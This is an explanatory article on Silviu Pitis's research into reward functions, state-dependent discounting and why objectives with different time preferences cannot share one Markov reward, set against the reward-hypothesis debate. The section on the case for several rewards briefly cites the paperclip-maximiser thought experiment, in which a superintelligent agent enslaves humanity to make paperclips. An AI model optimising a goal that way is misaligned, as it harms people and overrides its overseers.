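# Silviu Pitis on reward specification and the limits of scalar Markov reward

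## The claim that one reward signal is enough

Silviu Pitis is a computer scientist who studies which objectives people can rationally give an artificial agent. He works mainly on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The usual objective is a sum of rewards in which later rewards are discounted at a fixed rate. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) argues from axioms that rational preferences may need a rate that varies with the situation. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) argues that an agent with several objectives may need a reward that depends on the past.

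Pitis graduated from Harvard Law School in 2015 and joined a New York law firm. According to *What do we want AI to optimize for?*, an October 2024 University of Toronto profile, he took a machine learning course while at the firm to see whether software could do some of his repetitive work. He then earned a master's degree at Georgia Tech and a PhD at Toronto, and held a postdoctoral fellowship in AI safety at the Vector Institute in Toronto. The University of Michigan's *CSE welcomes six new faculty* announced that he would join as an assistant professor in autumn 2026.

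Pitis told the Toronto interviewer that his question has always been what objective AI should optimise and, if designers pool the values of a society, "what weights do we use, and whose values?" He does not want agents simply to copy people, whom he treats as rough proxies for an ideal they aim at but cannot fully describe. He takes the same view in the 2019 paper, where he cites a review that found little evidence that people discount the future as the standard model predicts. He replies that this does not invalidate discounting, because people regularly fail to be rational. He does want agents to be consistent, and said in the profile that as they get stronger, "we should demand that the objectives of the model's internal systems be consistent."

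Pitis's doctoral thesis, *Leveraging Structure to Represent Tasks in Sequential Decision Making* (March 2025), presents the two axiomatic results alongside work on causal models and the geometry of goals. The common idea is that complicated goals and dynamics become tractable when one can write them as sums of smaller parts. Pitis adds that general-purpose alignment "may ultimately prove intractable". His 2023 theorem shows one limit of the idea, since it concerns well-behaved objectives whose sum is not well behaved.

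### Rewards, discounts and rational preference

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state after action a in state s, a reward R(s,a), and a discount factor γ, normally at least 0 and less than 1. (In tasks that end, such as games, γ can be 1.) A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The value of a policy from a starting state s₀ is the expected discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

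V(s₀) = E[R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + …]

Equivalently, the value now is the reward now plus γ times the expected value one step later.

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 5 now or wait three steps for a reward of 10. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 now, so the agent waits. With γ = 0.5, it is worth 1.25, so the agent takes the 5. The discount factor therefore expresses a time preference. When γ is close to 1, small changes to it have a large effect on the value of long-term rewards. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.990 and about 111 at γ = 0.991.

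A reward is Markov if it depends only on the current state and action. Rewarding a cleaning robot for each minute the floor is clean is Markov if the state records whether the floor is clean. Rewarding it only for the first mopping of the day is Markov only if the state also records whether the robot has already mopped that day. Researchers call adding this record state augmentation. Whether a reward is Markov therefore depends on how the state is described.

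None of this began as a theory of rational goals. Richard Bellman's MDP of 1957 arose from a problem about replacing equipment, and Pitis points out that nobody had since established that a fixed discount suits general use, for example as a model of human preferences. For a standard of rationality he goes to decision theory, and to the conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern placed on preferences between gambles. In the version that Pitis uses, the VNM axioms are these:

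- Asymmetry: an agent that prefers p to q does not also prefer q to p.
- Negative transitivity: an agent that does not prefer p to q, and does not prefer q to r, does not prefer p to r.
- Independence: an agent that prefers p to q keeps that preference when both become part of a larger gamble, with the same chance of getting r instead.
- Continuity: if an agent prefers p to q and q to r, then some gamble between p and r is better than q, and some other gamble between them is worse than q.

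Preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when some function V gives each outcome a number such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected V. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Pitis applies the theorem to what he calls prospects, each of which is the whole random future that follows from a starting state and a policy. So the axioms give each prospect a single number. They do not split that number into rewards for separate steps, and they imply nothing about discounting or memory.

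Decision theorists have disputed the axioms for decades, particularly independence. But Pitis proves that the preferences of any standard MDP satisfy all of them, so defenders of the standard model have little basis for rejecting them.

### Reward is enough

Reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected cumulative sum of a scalar (single-number) signal. Lecture slides from McGill University (2022) credit this statement, the reward hypothesis, to Sutton in 2004 and Michael Littman in 2017.

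In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, propose the bolder hypothesis that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward" by an agent in its environment. They warn against confusing this with the reward hypothesis, which is about the goals a reward can express. Their hypothesis is about the abilities that appear when an agent pursues any one such goal.

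Silver and colleagues argue that even simple goals require many abilities in a rich environment. A squirrel that minimises hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead other squirrels about where they are. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, received a reward in Go only at the end of each game, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and it discovered new openings and learned to play safe when ahead. Silver and colleagues also imagine an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To do this well, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, or found a company. They don't guarantee how fast an agent would learn this way, and they present it only as a conjecture that such learning would work in practice.

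"Reward is Enough" is much briefer about what a reward can express. It says that a scalar signal "can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time" and different attitudes to risk. It treats research on multiple objectives as the study of special cases, which a solution to the general problem would cover. Pitis's work bears on the claim about weighted combinations, which the paper does not prove. A reward can easily express a weighted sum or a particular trade-off over time, but Pitis's 2023 theorem is about adding up objectives that each have a different trade-off over time.

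### The case for several rewards

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that the problem is using a single number as the reward. Most real decisions involve conflicting aims, so they would give the agent a vector of rewards, with one entry for each aim. In their view this is also more general, since a single reward is a vector with one entry.

Their technical objection is to weighted sums. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. The (4, 4) policy is a compromise, and neither of the others beats it on both objectives. Yet no choice of weights selects it. If the weights add up to 1, its weighted score is always 4, while the better of the other two always scores at least 5.

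Someone who cares only about the average on each objective loses nothing by using weights, because a coin toss between the extreme policies gives (5, 5) on average, which is better than (4, 4). The objection applies when someone wants both objectives served on the same occasion, such as a designer who requires a minimum level of safety on every trip a car makes.

In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley consider a goal of this sort, maximising one objective provided that another reaches a threshold. A scalar reward can express this goal if the state includes a running total for each objective and the agent receives no reward until the end of the episode. Learning then becomes slow, and they ask why the agent should not learn directly from the totals, since it has them anyway. This is a reasonable engineering argument for vector rewards, but it fails as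 an argument about what a scalar can express, because a scalar is enough once the state includes a record of the past.

Some goals can't be expressed by a scalar reward, but they also violate the VNM axioms. One is to maximise the lower of two average scores. An agent with this goal ranks (10, 0) and (0, 10) as equally bad and a coin toss between them as better than either, which the axioms forbid. Another is the lexicographic ordering that Vamplew and colleagues mention, where the agent compares options on safety first and considers anything else only to break ties. Such an agent would refuse even a huge increase in profit if it carried the slightest extra risk, which violates continuity. Pitis keeps the axioms, so he has no reason to give up scalar reward, though one may think these goals are grounds for rejecting the axioms instead.

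Vamplew and colleagues come closest to Pitis's concerns when they argue from biology that pain calls for an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. They conclude that the two "could not be aggregated in a single reward signal", because they matter on different time scales. The observation is good, but the conclusion is too strong. Pitis later proved that objectives with different discount factors cannot, in general, share one Markov reward. They can still share one scalar reward if the agent keeps track of the past.

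The rest of the reply concerns safety. The pebble collector reminded Vamplew and colleagues of the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent enslaves humanity and consumes all available resources to make paperclips. They argue that separate rewards for safety or for obeying the law would make this less likely. Overseers could also see which trade-off the agent had made, and an agent that had learned about each objective separately could adjust quickly when people's priorities changed. These advantages could be real even if a scalar can express every goal worth having, because they concern where the objectives are weighed. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley acknowledge that a multi-objective agent also converts its reward vector into a single number, but it does so internally.

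After a 2015 talk on multi-objective learning, Sutton reportedly said that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, however, Silver and Sutton (2025) grant that pursuing a single reward signal does not, on the surface, seem to produce a general-purpose AI that users can steer. They suggest a neural network that maps the agent's interactions with the user and the environment to a scalar reward. The reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter, or use exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. User feedback would then correct the network over time.

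Silver and Sutton therefore keep reward as a single number, and a footnote restates the 2021 hypothesis. But the agent's designers no longer have to fix the reward function in advance. Because the function takes a record of interactions as input, it can also depend on earlier events, although Silver and Sutton do not present this as a departure from Markov reward.

### One number, no memory, one discount

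The debate tends to merge three independent claims: that reward is a single number, that it is Markov, and that the discount factor is fixed. They are easy to confuse because the textbook MDP includes all three. But a vector of rewards can be Markov, a scalar reward can depend on a week of past behaviour, and the discount can vary between states even when the reward is both scalar and Markov.

*Reward is enough* defends only the use of a single number as the reward. Silver and colleagues let the environment, which issues the reward, respond to the whole history of observations and actions. They also allow the objective to be a discounted sum, a sum over finitely many steps or an average per step. Vamplew and colleagues argue against using a single number. Neither group says much about whether the discount must be fixed.

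Pitis disputes the other two claims. He derives a discount Γ(s,a) that can vary with the state and action, rather than a fixed γ. He rejects Markov reward only when an agent combines objectives with different time preferences, and even then he means only that the reward is not Markov in the state that the separate objectives use. When the time preferences agree, he defends the ordinary weighted sum that Vamplew and colleagues criticise. He writes that his 2023 theorem pushes Sutton's hypothesis "to its limits", which is accurate because the goal is still to maximise one number, but the usual way of computing it no longer works. His case against the fixed discount is more basic than his case against Markov reward because it applies even to a single agent with a single set of preferences.

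## Why a fixed discount cannot represent every rational preference

Pitis begins his 2019 argument with an agent that walks along the side of a cliff forever. The agent can step down one level at a time between three parallel paths but cannot climb back up. Walking forever on the low path is worth 100, on the middle path 0 and on the high path 50. From the middle path, stepping down at once is worth 80, and walking one step first is worth 70. From the high path, going straight down to the low path is worth 70, and walking one step first is worth 60.

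These numbers don't look irrational, but no MDP with a fixed discount factor and three states, one for each path, can reproduce them. Suppose γ = 0.9. Walking one step on the middle path and then stepping down is worth the reward for that step plus 0.9 × 80. This has to equal 70, so the reward is −2. On the high path, the reward plus 0.9 × 70 has to equal 60, so the reward is −3. An agent that never steps down collects the same reward at every step, and the discounted total is ten times that reward. In this MDP, staying on the middle path is therefore worth −20 and staying on the high path −30, which reverses their order.

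| What the agent does | Utility | Value with γ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stays on the low path | 100 | 100 |
| Starts in the middle, goes down at once | 80 | 80 |
| Starts in the middle, goes down after one step | 70 | 70 |
| Stays in the middle | 0 | −20 |
| Starts at the top, goes down at once | 70 | 70 |
| Starts at the top, goes down after one step | 60 | 60 |
| Stays at the top | 50 | −30 |

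Changing γ does not help. For any γ, the reward for staying is 70 − 80γ on the middle path and 60 − 70γ on the high path. The difference is 10(1 − γ), which adds up to 10 over an endless discounted walk for every γ below 1. So every fixed discount puts the middle path 10 points above the high path, when it should be 50 points below.

The utilities determine how steeply the agent discounts on each path. At the top, going down at once is 20 points better than staying forever, and going down after one step is 10 points better, so one step of delay halves the advantage, a factor of 0.5. In the middle, one step of delay reduces the advantage from 80 to 70, a factor of 0.875. A fixed γ cannot represent these preferences because it would have to equal both 0.5 and 0.875.

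### Preferences over prospects

A defender of the fixed discount could reply that an agent with these preferences is irrational. To test this claim against the VNM axioms, Pitis first has to decide what the agent's preferences are about.

Preferences could be defined over trajectories, which are realised sequences of states and actions. Pitis rejects this because a trajectory leaves out what could have happened. Suppose a driver overtakes on a blind bend and meets nobody. The outcome was fine but the decision was reckless, and it is unclear which of these a preference between trajectories should reflect. To judge the decision, one must also assume how the driver would have handled an oncoming car. Without further assumptions, one could rank the same two trajectories in opposite ways, which violates asymmetry. Policies alone do not work either, because one policy may be better than another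 in one part of the environment and worse in a different part.

Pitis therefore uses prospects, because none of their uncertainty has been resolved yet. A prospect is written (s,Π), where s is the starting state and Π is the policy. Using prospects requires two devices.

The Markov preference assumption is that preferences between prospects do not depend on the time or on what happened earlier. Many reinforcement learning agents already choose based only on the current state, so Pitis suggests treating the assumption as a constraint on design. He also shows that a designer can make it true by construction, by treating two histories as the same state only if they end in the same place and lead to the same preferences about what comes next. However, a simple environment may then need infinitely many states.

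The other device is a veil of ignorance, a term Pitis borrows from the philosopher John Rawls. A real agent chooses only between prospects that start in its current state. To put all prospects on one scale, Pitis imagines an agent that chooses between them before it knows which state it will start in. He argues that this is not entirely hypothetical, since a designer can set an agent's internal state to anything and may be unsure which history that state represents.

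Pitis writes that it is "admittedly difficult to express empirical preference over prospects". People can watch two video clips of a robot and say which they prefer, but they cannot easily compare two complete futures with uncertain outcomes. His framework therefore gives designers a standard for judging objectives, but not a way to obtain them from people.

### How consistency leads to a variable discount

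Pitis adds three axioms to the VNM axioms:

- Irrelevance of unrealizable actions: if two policies produce the same random future from a given state, the agent is indifferent between them. It does not matter what each policy would do in situations that never arise.
- Dynamic consistency: the agent prefers taking action a and then following Π to taking a and then following Ω exactly when, after taking a, it prefers Π to Ω.
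- Horizon continuity: if the agent follows Π for n steps and then switches to Ω, the utility approaches that of following Π forever as n grows.

Pitis's 2023 paper drops the axiom about unrealizable actions because it defines a prospect as the random future itself. Dynamic consistency applies only to preferences before and after the agent acts, but before it sees the result. An agent can thus prefer Π overall and still prefer Ω in some of the states where it might end up.

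The generalised formula for value follows in a few steps. Let U be the utility function that the VNM theorem provides. Fix a state s and an action a, and consider the policies the agent might follow afterwards. One way to score a policy Π is by U(s,aΠ), the utility of taking a now and following Π from then on. Another is by E[U(s′,Π)], the expected utility of following Π from the next state s′. Dynamic consistency implies that both scores rank all policies in the same order. They also agree about gambles between policies, since choosing a policy at random is itself a policy. But by the VNM theorem, two utility functions that agree about all gambles can differ only in their zero and their unit, as the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales do. So one score must equal a constant plus a positive multiple of the other:

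U(s,aΠ) = R(s,a) + Γ(s,a)E[U(s′,Π)]

The constant is the reward and the multiple is the discount. The proof does not require the multiple to be the same for every state and action, so a fixed discount is a special case. The result also holds without treating the agent's own random choices as gambles. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) applies the VNM axioms only to deterministic policies and to lotteries between them that nature draws, and the same proof works.

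This formula can represent the preferences in the cliff example. For a step along the high path, let R = 25 and Γ = 0.5. Staying forever is then worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, and going down after one step is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60. For a step along the middle path, let R = 0 and Γ = 0.875. Staying forever is then worth 0, and going down after one step is worth 0.875 × 80 = 70. Pitis shows that these preferences satisfy all seven axioms, so a defender of the fixed discount cannot call them irrational without rejecting an axiom that every standard MDP satisfies. The example shows that such preferences are coherent, but its numbers are invented, so it doesn't show that anyone has them.

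### Discounts above 1

The formula requires Γ to be positive but does not require it to be less than 1. R. F. Meyer in 1976 and L. G. Epstein in 1983 derived similar formulas and concluded that the discount can never exceed 1. They assumed that every trajectory has a utility and that these utilities are bounded. If some action had a discount above 1, repeating it more and more times before a fixed continuation would make the utility grow without limit.

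Pitis replies that some of these trajectories are impossible, and that a rational agent needs no opinion about them. A chess program does not have to evaluate a game in which the same pawn moves to e4 over and over again. He gives a variant of the cliff in which the agent trips half the time when it tries to stay on the high path, and slides down to the middle. Let Γ for this action be 1.2, and suppose that an agent that trips then steps down to the low path, which is worth 80. The utility X of trying to stay on top satisfies

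X = 25 + 1.2(0.5X + 0.5 × 80)

so X = 182.5. The discounted rewards of an agent that never tripped would be infinite, but the probability of never tripping is zero. Each attempt multiplies later value by 1.2 but succeeds only half the time, so the effective factor is 0.6.

Horizon continuity excludes cases where value diverges. In his 2026 paper, Pitis calls actions with a discount above 1 amplifying, and mentions investments as an example. He considers an agent with a safe action (reward 10, discount 0.5) and a risky one (reward −25, discount 2). Always taking the safe action is worth 20. Taking the risky action once beforehand reduces this to 15, twice to 5 and three times to −15. The utility keeps falling without converging as risky steps are added, so these preferences violate horizon continuity. Horizon continuity therefore still requires discounting in the long run, though not at every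 step.

### Right about the best policy, wrong about the others

Pitis also proves a result that limits his own claim. Take any preferences that satisfy his axioms and have an optimal policy, and pick any fixed γ from 0 up to but not including 1. Then exactly one reward function gives an MDP in which that policy is optimal and every state and action has the correct optimal value. Pitis calls this the optimizing MDP. Its reward is

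R(s,a) = U\*(s,a) − γE[U\*(s′)]

where U\* is the utility of acting optimally from then on. The faulty model of the cliff with γ = 0.9 is itself an optimizing MDP. It correctly tells the agent to go down at once, and correctly values this at 80 from the middle and 70 from the top. An agent that always finds the best policy would never notice the error.

A standard MDP can therefore also explain any optimal behaviour that Pitis considers rational. Researchers who infer a reward from an agent's behaviour will find one even if the agent's real discount varies, but that reward may mislead them about how the agent values the options it did not choose.

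The error matters for suboptimal agents. Suppose an agent at the top of the cliff has learned to step down once but not twice. It can stay at the top, worth 50 on Pitis's numbers, or drop to the middle and stay there, worth −2. In the optimizing MDP with γ = 0.9, these options have values of −30 and −20, so the agent drops to the middle. A real agent could face this choice without any veil of ignorance.

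An agent that does better in the optimizing MDP can do worse in reality. Pitis proves that, with finitely many states, the loss in true utility is a linear function of the loss in the optimizing MDP, but the function mixes losses from different states and is not monotonic. He adds that preferences about the world in general may be so complex that every intelligent agent, human or artificial, remains suboptimal. If so, the objective matters in practice only for how it ranks suboptimal policies.

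Designers could address this by giving the agent Γ along with the reward, but Γ is hard to specify because its values depend on how long a step lasts, just as an annual interest rate is higher than a monthly one. Pitis suggests that designers may find it easier to specify how much discounted time the agent should expect to spend in each state.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, start from the designer's task instead of from axioms. Alice has a task in mind, and Bob is an agent that maximises whatever reward she gives him. She cannot change the environment or the discount factor. Her task can take one of three forms:

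- A set of acceptable policies, which should all be optimal while every other policy scores lower.
- An ordering of policies, which may be partial. For example, Alice might name some great policies, some good ones and some to avoid.
- An ordering of trajectories of a given length. For example, Alice might want Bob to reach a goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least a subgoal in under twenty.

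Abel and colleagues prove that, for each of the three forms of task, some tasks have no Markov reward. Suppose Bob acts once in each of two states, and Alice wants him to choose a different action in each, so she prefers the sequences (a₁,a₂) and (a₂,a₁) to (a₁,a₁) and (a₂,a₂). Ranking (a₁,a₂) above (a₁,a₁) requires a higher reward for a₂ than for a₁ in the second state, but ranking (a₂,a₁) above (a₂,a₂) requires the reverse. A Markov reward cannot meet both requirements, because it cannot depend on what Bob did in the first state. Abel and colleagues show that the example works for all three forms, whatever the discount factor or transition probabilities. The same problem arises in a more natural task, where Bob must keep moving in one direction on a grid, whichever direction that is, and the state records only his position.

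Pitis's variable discount would not help Alice either. After any given first action, Γ multiplies both possible second rewards by the same positive number, so it cannot change which is larger. Alice's preferences violate dynamic consistency, at least while the state leaves out Bob's first action, so her task requires memory. The cliff walker's preferences are dynamically consistent and require a variable discount instead.

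Abel and colleagues also discuss a task in which Alice accepts one policy and rejects another that differs from it only in a state Bob never reaches. No reward function can rank one policy above the other. They note that Pitis's axiom about unrealizable actions rules out such preferences, and it is hard to see why a designer would want them.

Abel and colleagues can find a suitable reward when one exists. For a given policy, they compute how often Bob can expect to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is the sum of each frequency times its reward, so it is linear in the rewards. Each requirement that one policy beat another is then a linear inequality, and a standard linear program searches for rewards that satisfy all of them by the widest possible margin. If the best margin is zero, no Markov reward expresses the task. For a set of acceptable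 policies, they only need to compare the set with policies that differ from one of its members in a single state.

The method takes polynomial time, but a complete ordering of policies can be enormous because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. The method also assumes that Alice knows the environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

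### When a Markov reward is enough

Two later papers look for the exact conditions under which a Markov reward is enough. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, apply the VNM axioms to gambles over finite trajectories and add one axiom, memorylessness. Under this axiom, if two gambles about the future start from the same state, putting the same past before both does not change which is better. They prove that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when the utility of a trajectory equals a reward for its first transition plus a positive multiple of the utility of the rest. This is essentially Pitis's formula, and the multiple can again exceed 1.

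Removing the multiple requires a stronger axiom, additivity, which implies that the agent can optimise each part of a trajectory independently of the others. Utility is then a plain sum of rewards. A fixed discount fits this scheme if one treats γ as the probability that the interaction continues after each step.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, begin with gambles over finite histories of observations and actions, so that a goal does not depend on any particular environment. They first note that the VNM axioms alone make Sutton's reward hypothesis trivially true if the reward may depend on the whole past. The reward for each step is then just the increase in utility that the step brings. A Markov reward requires a further axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utility, it means that for any transition t and any two futures A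 and B,

u(t followed by A) − u(t followed by B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

An earlier transition can therefore shrink the difference between two futures but cannot reverse it. Alice's task violates the axiom because Bob's first action determines which second action is better. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy the VNM axioms and this one exactly when a Markov reward with a discount between 0 and 1 for each transition represents them. If the discounts can be any non-negative numbers, their axiom becomes equivalent to memorylessness.

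Pitis objects to starting with preferences over trajectories. In 2023 he cited Bowling and colleagues among those who do this, and repeated that such preferences need not satisfy asymmetry or independence, since people often consider what might have happened. He would derive them from preferences over prospects, by adding up the discounted rewards along each trajectory. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reply, in effect, that their approach is simpler because it needs only one extra axiom and its trajectories form a countable set, whereas prospects form a large continuous space.

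Pitis's objection is reasonable, but it matters less than one might expect. Under his own axioms, the utility of a prospect is also an expected sum of discounted rewards. An agent that cares about recklessness can represent that concern only by penalizing the reckless action, which the trajectory approach also allows. Prospects make the axioms easier to accept and trajectories are easier to show to people, but both lead to a discount that can vary.

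Later work also shows what must be assumed to get a fixed discount. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) require temporal γ-indifference with the same γ for every event. They drop the continuity axiom, so their rewards are vectors compared lexicographically, and the condition on γ is evidently separate from whether reward is scalar. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) uses a similar condition called fixed discount indifference. No principle of rationality seems to require such a condition. Bowling and colleagues point out that even ordinary practice departs from a fixed discount, because the discount drops to zero at the last step of tasks that end.

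For cases where the goal belongs to the designer, Bowling and colleagues propose that the designer supply rewards that are already discounted, so the agent only has to add them up. In the cliff example, however, the designer would have to halve all later rewards each time the agent took a step on the high path. The reward for a given step would then depend on the agent's past, so it would no longer be Markov in the three original states.

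## Why objectives with different discounts cannot share one Markov reward

The cliff walker had a single set of preferences. Pitis's 2023 paper considers agents that have to combine several, starting with an example he calls the Procrastinator's Peril. Every day an agent chooses between work and play. A day of play gives a reward of 0.5. Its discount factor is 0.5, because the agent cares much less about future play than about playing now. A day of work gives a reward of 0.3. Its discount factor is 0.9, because work tomorrow is almost as good as work today. The agent values a plan by adding its discounted rewards from play and work.

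| Plan | Value of play | Value of work | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Play forever | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But an agent without memory faces the same choice every day, so it plays forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

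Playing tomorrow instead of working gains 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and loses 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 when evaluated today, so it is slightly worse than working. When evaluated tomorrow, it gains 0.5 and loses 0.3, so it is better. The combined preferences therefore violate dynamic consistency, although each objective satisfies it separately.

No Markov reward can make playing once and then working forever the best plan. If one did, that plan would beat working forever. Adding a day of play to the start of both plans adds the same reward to each and multiplies the rest by the same positive discount, so their order stays the same. Playing twice would then beat playing once, which contradicts the assumption that playing once is best. The argument holds even if play and work days have different discounts, so the variable discount of 2019 does not avoid the problem. By the agent's own totals, its best option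 without memory is to work every day, which gives 3.00.

### Why the combined value has to be a weighted sum

One might suspect that the mistake was to add up the two values. Pitis argues that a rational agent has no alternative. He requires the combined preferences to satisfy the VNM axioms and dynamic consistency, like the individual ones, and adds three conditions on how they relate:

- Pareto indifference: if every individual preference is indifferent between two prospects, so is the combined preference.
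- Unrestricted domain: the method of combining works for any individual preferences that satisfy the axioms, including preferences that conflict or have different discounts.
- Sensitivity: each individual preference can make a difference to the combined one.

Economists often use a stronger Pareto condition, under which the combined preference must also favour whatever everyone favours. Pitis chooses the weaker condition because a designer may want to count some preferences negatively. For example, if everyone except a sociopath is indifferent, the agent may do the opposite of what the sociopath wants.

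The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the VNM axioms and Pareto indifference together leave only one way to combine preferences:

V_Σ = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …

Here V₁, V₂, … are the individual utilities, V_Σ is the combined utility, and c and the weights are constants. Roughly, Pareto indifference implies that the combined utility depends only on the individual utilities, and the VNM axioms imply that the utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, for the individuals and the combination alike. A function that preserves averages in this way must be linear. The weights are the same in every state and for every policy, and sensitivity ensures that none is zero.

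Other theorems allow curved functions, such as the sum of the logarithms of utilities, which gives more weight to people who are badly off. Pitis points out that the utilities in such a function cannot all be VNM utilities.

### The proof

Pitis derives the contradiction by computing one quantity in two ways. An agent takes action a in state s. For this step, its two objectives have discounts γ₁ and γ₂, and the combined preference has discount γ_Σ. After taking a, the agent could follow either of two policies. Measured from the next state, the first policy's advantage over the second is D₁ on objective 1 and D₂ on objective 2.

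How large is the combined advantage before the agent takes a? Discounting first and combining afterwards gives w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂, since the reward for a is the same under both policies and cancels out. Combining first and discounting afterwards gives γ_Σ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂). The two have to agree:

w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂ = γ_Σ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂)

If two policies are equally good on objective 2 but not on objective 1, then D₂ = 0 and the equation reduces to w₁γ₁ = w₁γ_Σ. If they are equally good on objective 1 but not on objective 2, it reduces to w₂γ₂ = w₂γ_Σ. Since neither weight is zero, γ₁ = γ_Σ = γ₂. But unrestricted domain allows objectives with different discounts, so no combined preference can meet all the conditions.

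To show that suitable policies exist, Pitis takes three policies that the two objectives rank in opposite orders. For each objective, choosing at random between the top and bottom policies is exactly as good as choosing the middle one if the odds are right, but the right odds differ between the objectives.

The equation fails in the Procrastinator's Peril. With both weights set to 1, playing tomorrow instead of working has an advantage of 0.5 on play and −0.3 on work. The left side is then −0.02 and the right side is 0.2γ_Σ, so no positive discount γ_Σ makes them equal.

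Pitis, Bailey and Ba presented an early version of the argument at a 2022 workshop, under the title *Rational Multi-Objective Agents Must Admit Non-Markov Reward Representations*. That title and the title of a later version, *Multi-Objective Agency Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, are too broad, because the result depends on diverse time preferences, which the final title mentions. If all objectives have the same discount, the agent can add up their weighted rewards at each step, and the sum is a Markov reward. Pitis presents this as a justification for the ordinary weighted sum, which researchers had often used without one. When the discounts differ, the combined objective is still a single number, but the reward has to depend on the past.

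### Two owners with the same rewards

The example does not depend on the conflict between work and play, as Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) show in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*. They imagine two owners of a hotel who receive identical payments. Each now earns $3 million a year. If they renovate, each pays $1 million once and earns $6 million in every later year. The owner with a discount factor of 2/3 would renovate at once, but the owner with a discount factor of 1/3 would never do it.

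The owners' discounted payoffs sum to $13 million if they renovate at once and $13.5 million if they never do. The sum is highest, at about $14.1 million, if they wait exactly two years. Like the procrastinator, owners who forgot how long they had waited would decide every year to wait two more, and would never renovate. Renovating with probability 1/4 each year yields about $13.7 million, which is more than the other two memoryless policies, renovating at once or never, but less than waiting exactly two years.

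Adding up the weights that the owners give to a dollar received in a given year shows why. The total is 2 for this year, 1 for next year, 5/9 for the year after and 1/3 for the year after that. The combined discount factor therefore starts at 0.5, rises to 0.56 and then 0.6, and approaches 2/3, because the impatient owner's share of the total shrinks. Together the owners discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, although neither does so alone.

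Economists had found the same effect earlier. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) proved that if members of a group choosing a common stream of consumption differ at all in time preference, every Pareto-efficient method of combining their utilities is time-inconsistent unless it makes one member a dictator. Adding up the utilities always produces a bias towards the present. In their laboratory experiments, three quarters of the people who chose on behalf of others showed this bias, and fewer than 2 percent were consistent over time.

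Another economics paper, *Collective intertemporal choice*, distinguishes time consistency from time invariance. Preferences are time consistent if the best plan today remains the best plan later, and time invariant if they stay the same when everything shifts to a later date. The two properties coincide for individuals with a fixed discount, but a group can have one without the other. The hotel owners can follow their two-year plan consistently if they keep counting from the year in which they made it, but not if they restart the count each year.

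Bahmani and colleagues prove that a step counter is all the memory an agent needs to maximise such a sum. In the long run the most patient person's interests outweigh everyone else's, so the agent eventually follows that person's best plan, using the others' preferences to break ties. Their algorithm finds this plan, then works backwards to the early steps where departing from it increases the sum. It runs in polynomial time if the discounts are not too close together. If they are nearly equal, the departures can continue for a long time. In one example, with discounts of about 0.526 and 0.524, the agent takes 762 steps to settle into the plan.

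The problem is no easier without memory. Bahmani and colleagues prove that deciding whether a memoryless strategy can reach a given total is NP-hard, even for two people with identical rewards. They start with the sum of utilities, whereas Pitis derives it from axioms, so their result is still useful to someone who rejects one of his axioms but wants to maximise the sum.

A single agent may also need memory if it does not discount at a constant rate. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) studies general discounting, which can make an agent reverse its preference between a smaller payment and a later, larger one as time passes. A policy that depends only on the current state cannot represent these reversals.

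### Which premise could give way

The Markov property, which none of Pitis's axioms states, enters through the Markov preference assumption and the veil of ignorance, which let the agent compare futures that start in different states. Harsanyi's theorem relies on these comparisons to give one set of weights for all states, and the proof above uses those weights both before and after the action. Pitis gives up the premise of fixed weights and lets them change with the agent's history, which removes the contradiction.

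It is also the easiest to doubt, since no real agent chooses from behind a veil of ignorance. But the practical problem arises even without the veil. The agent in the Procrastinator's Peril has only one state. Anyone who accepts today's totals will want it to play once and then work, and no Markov reward can make it do that.

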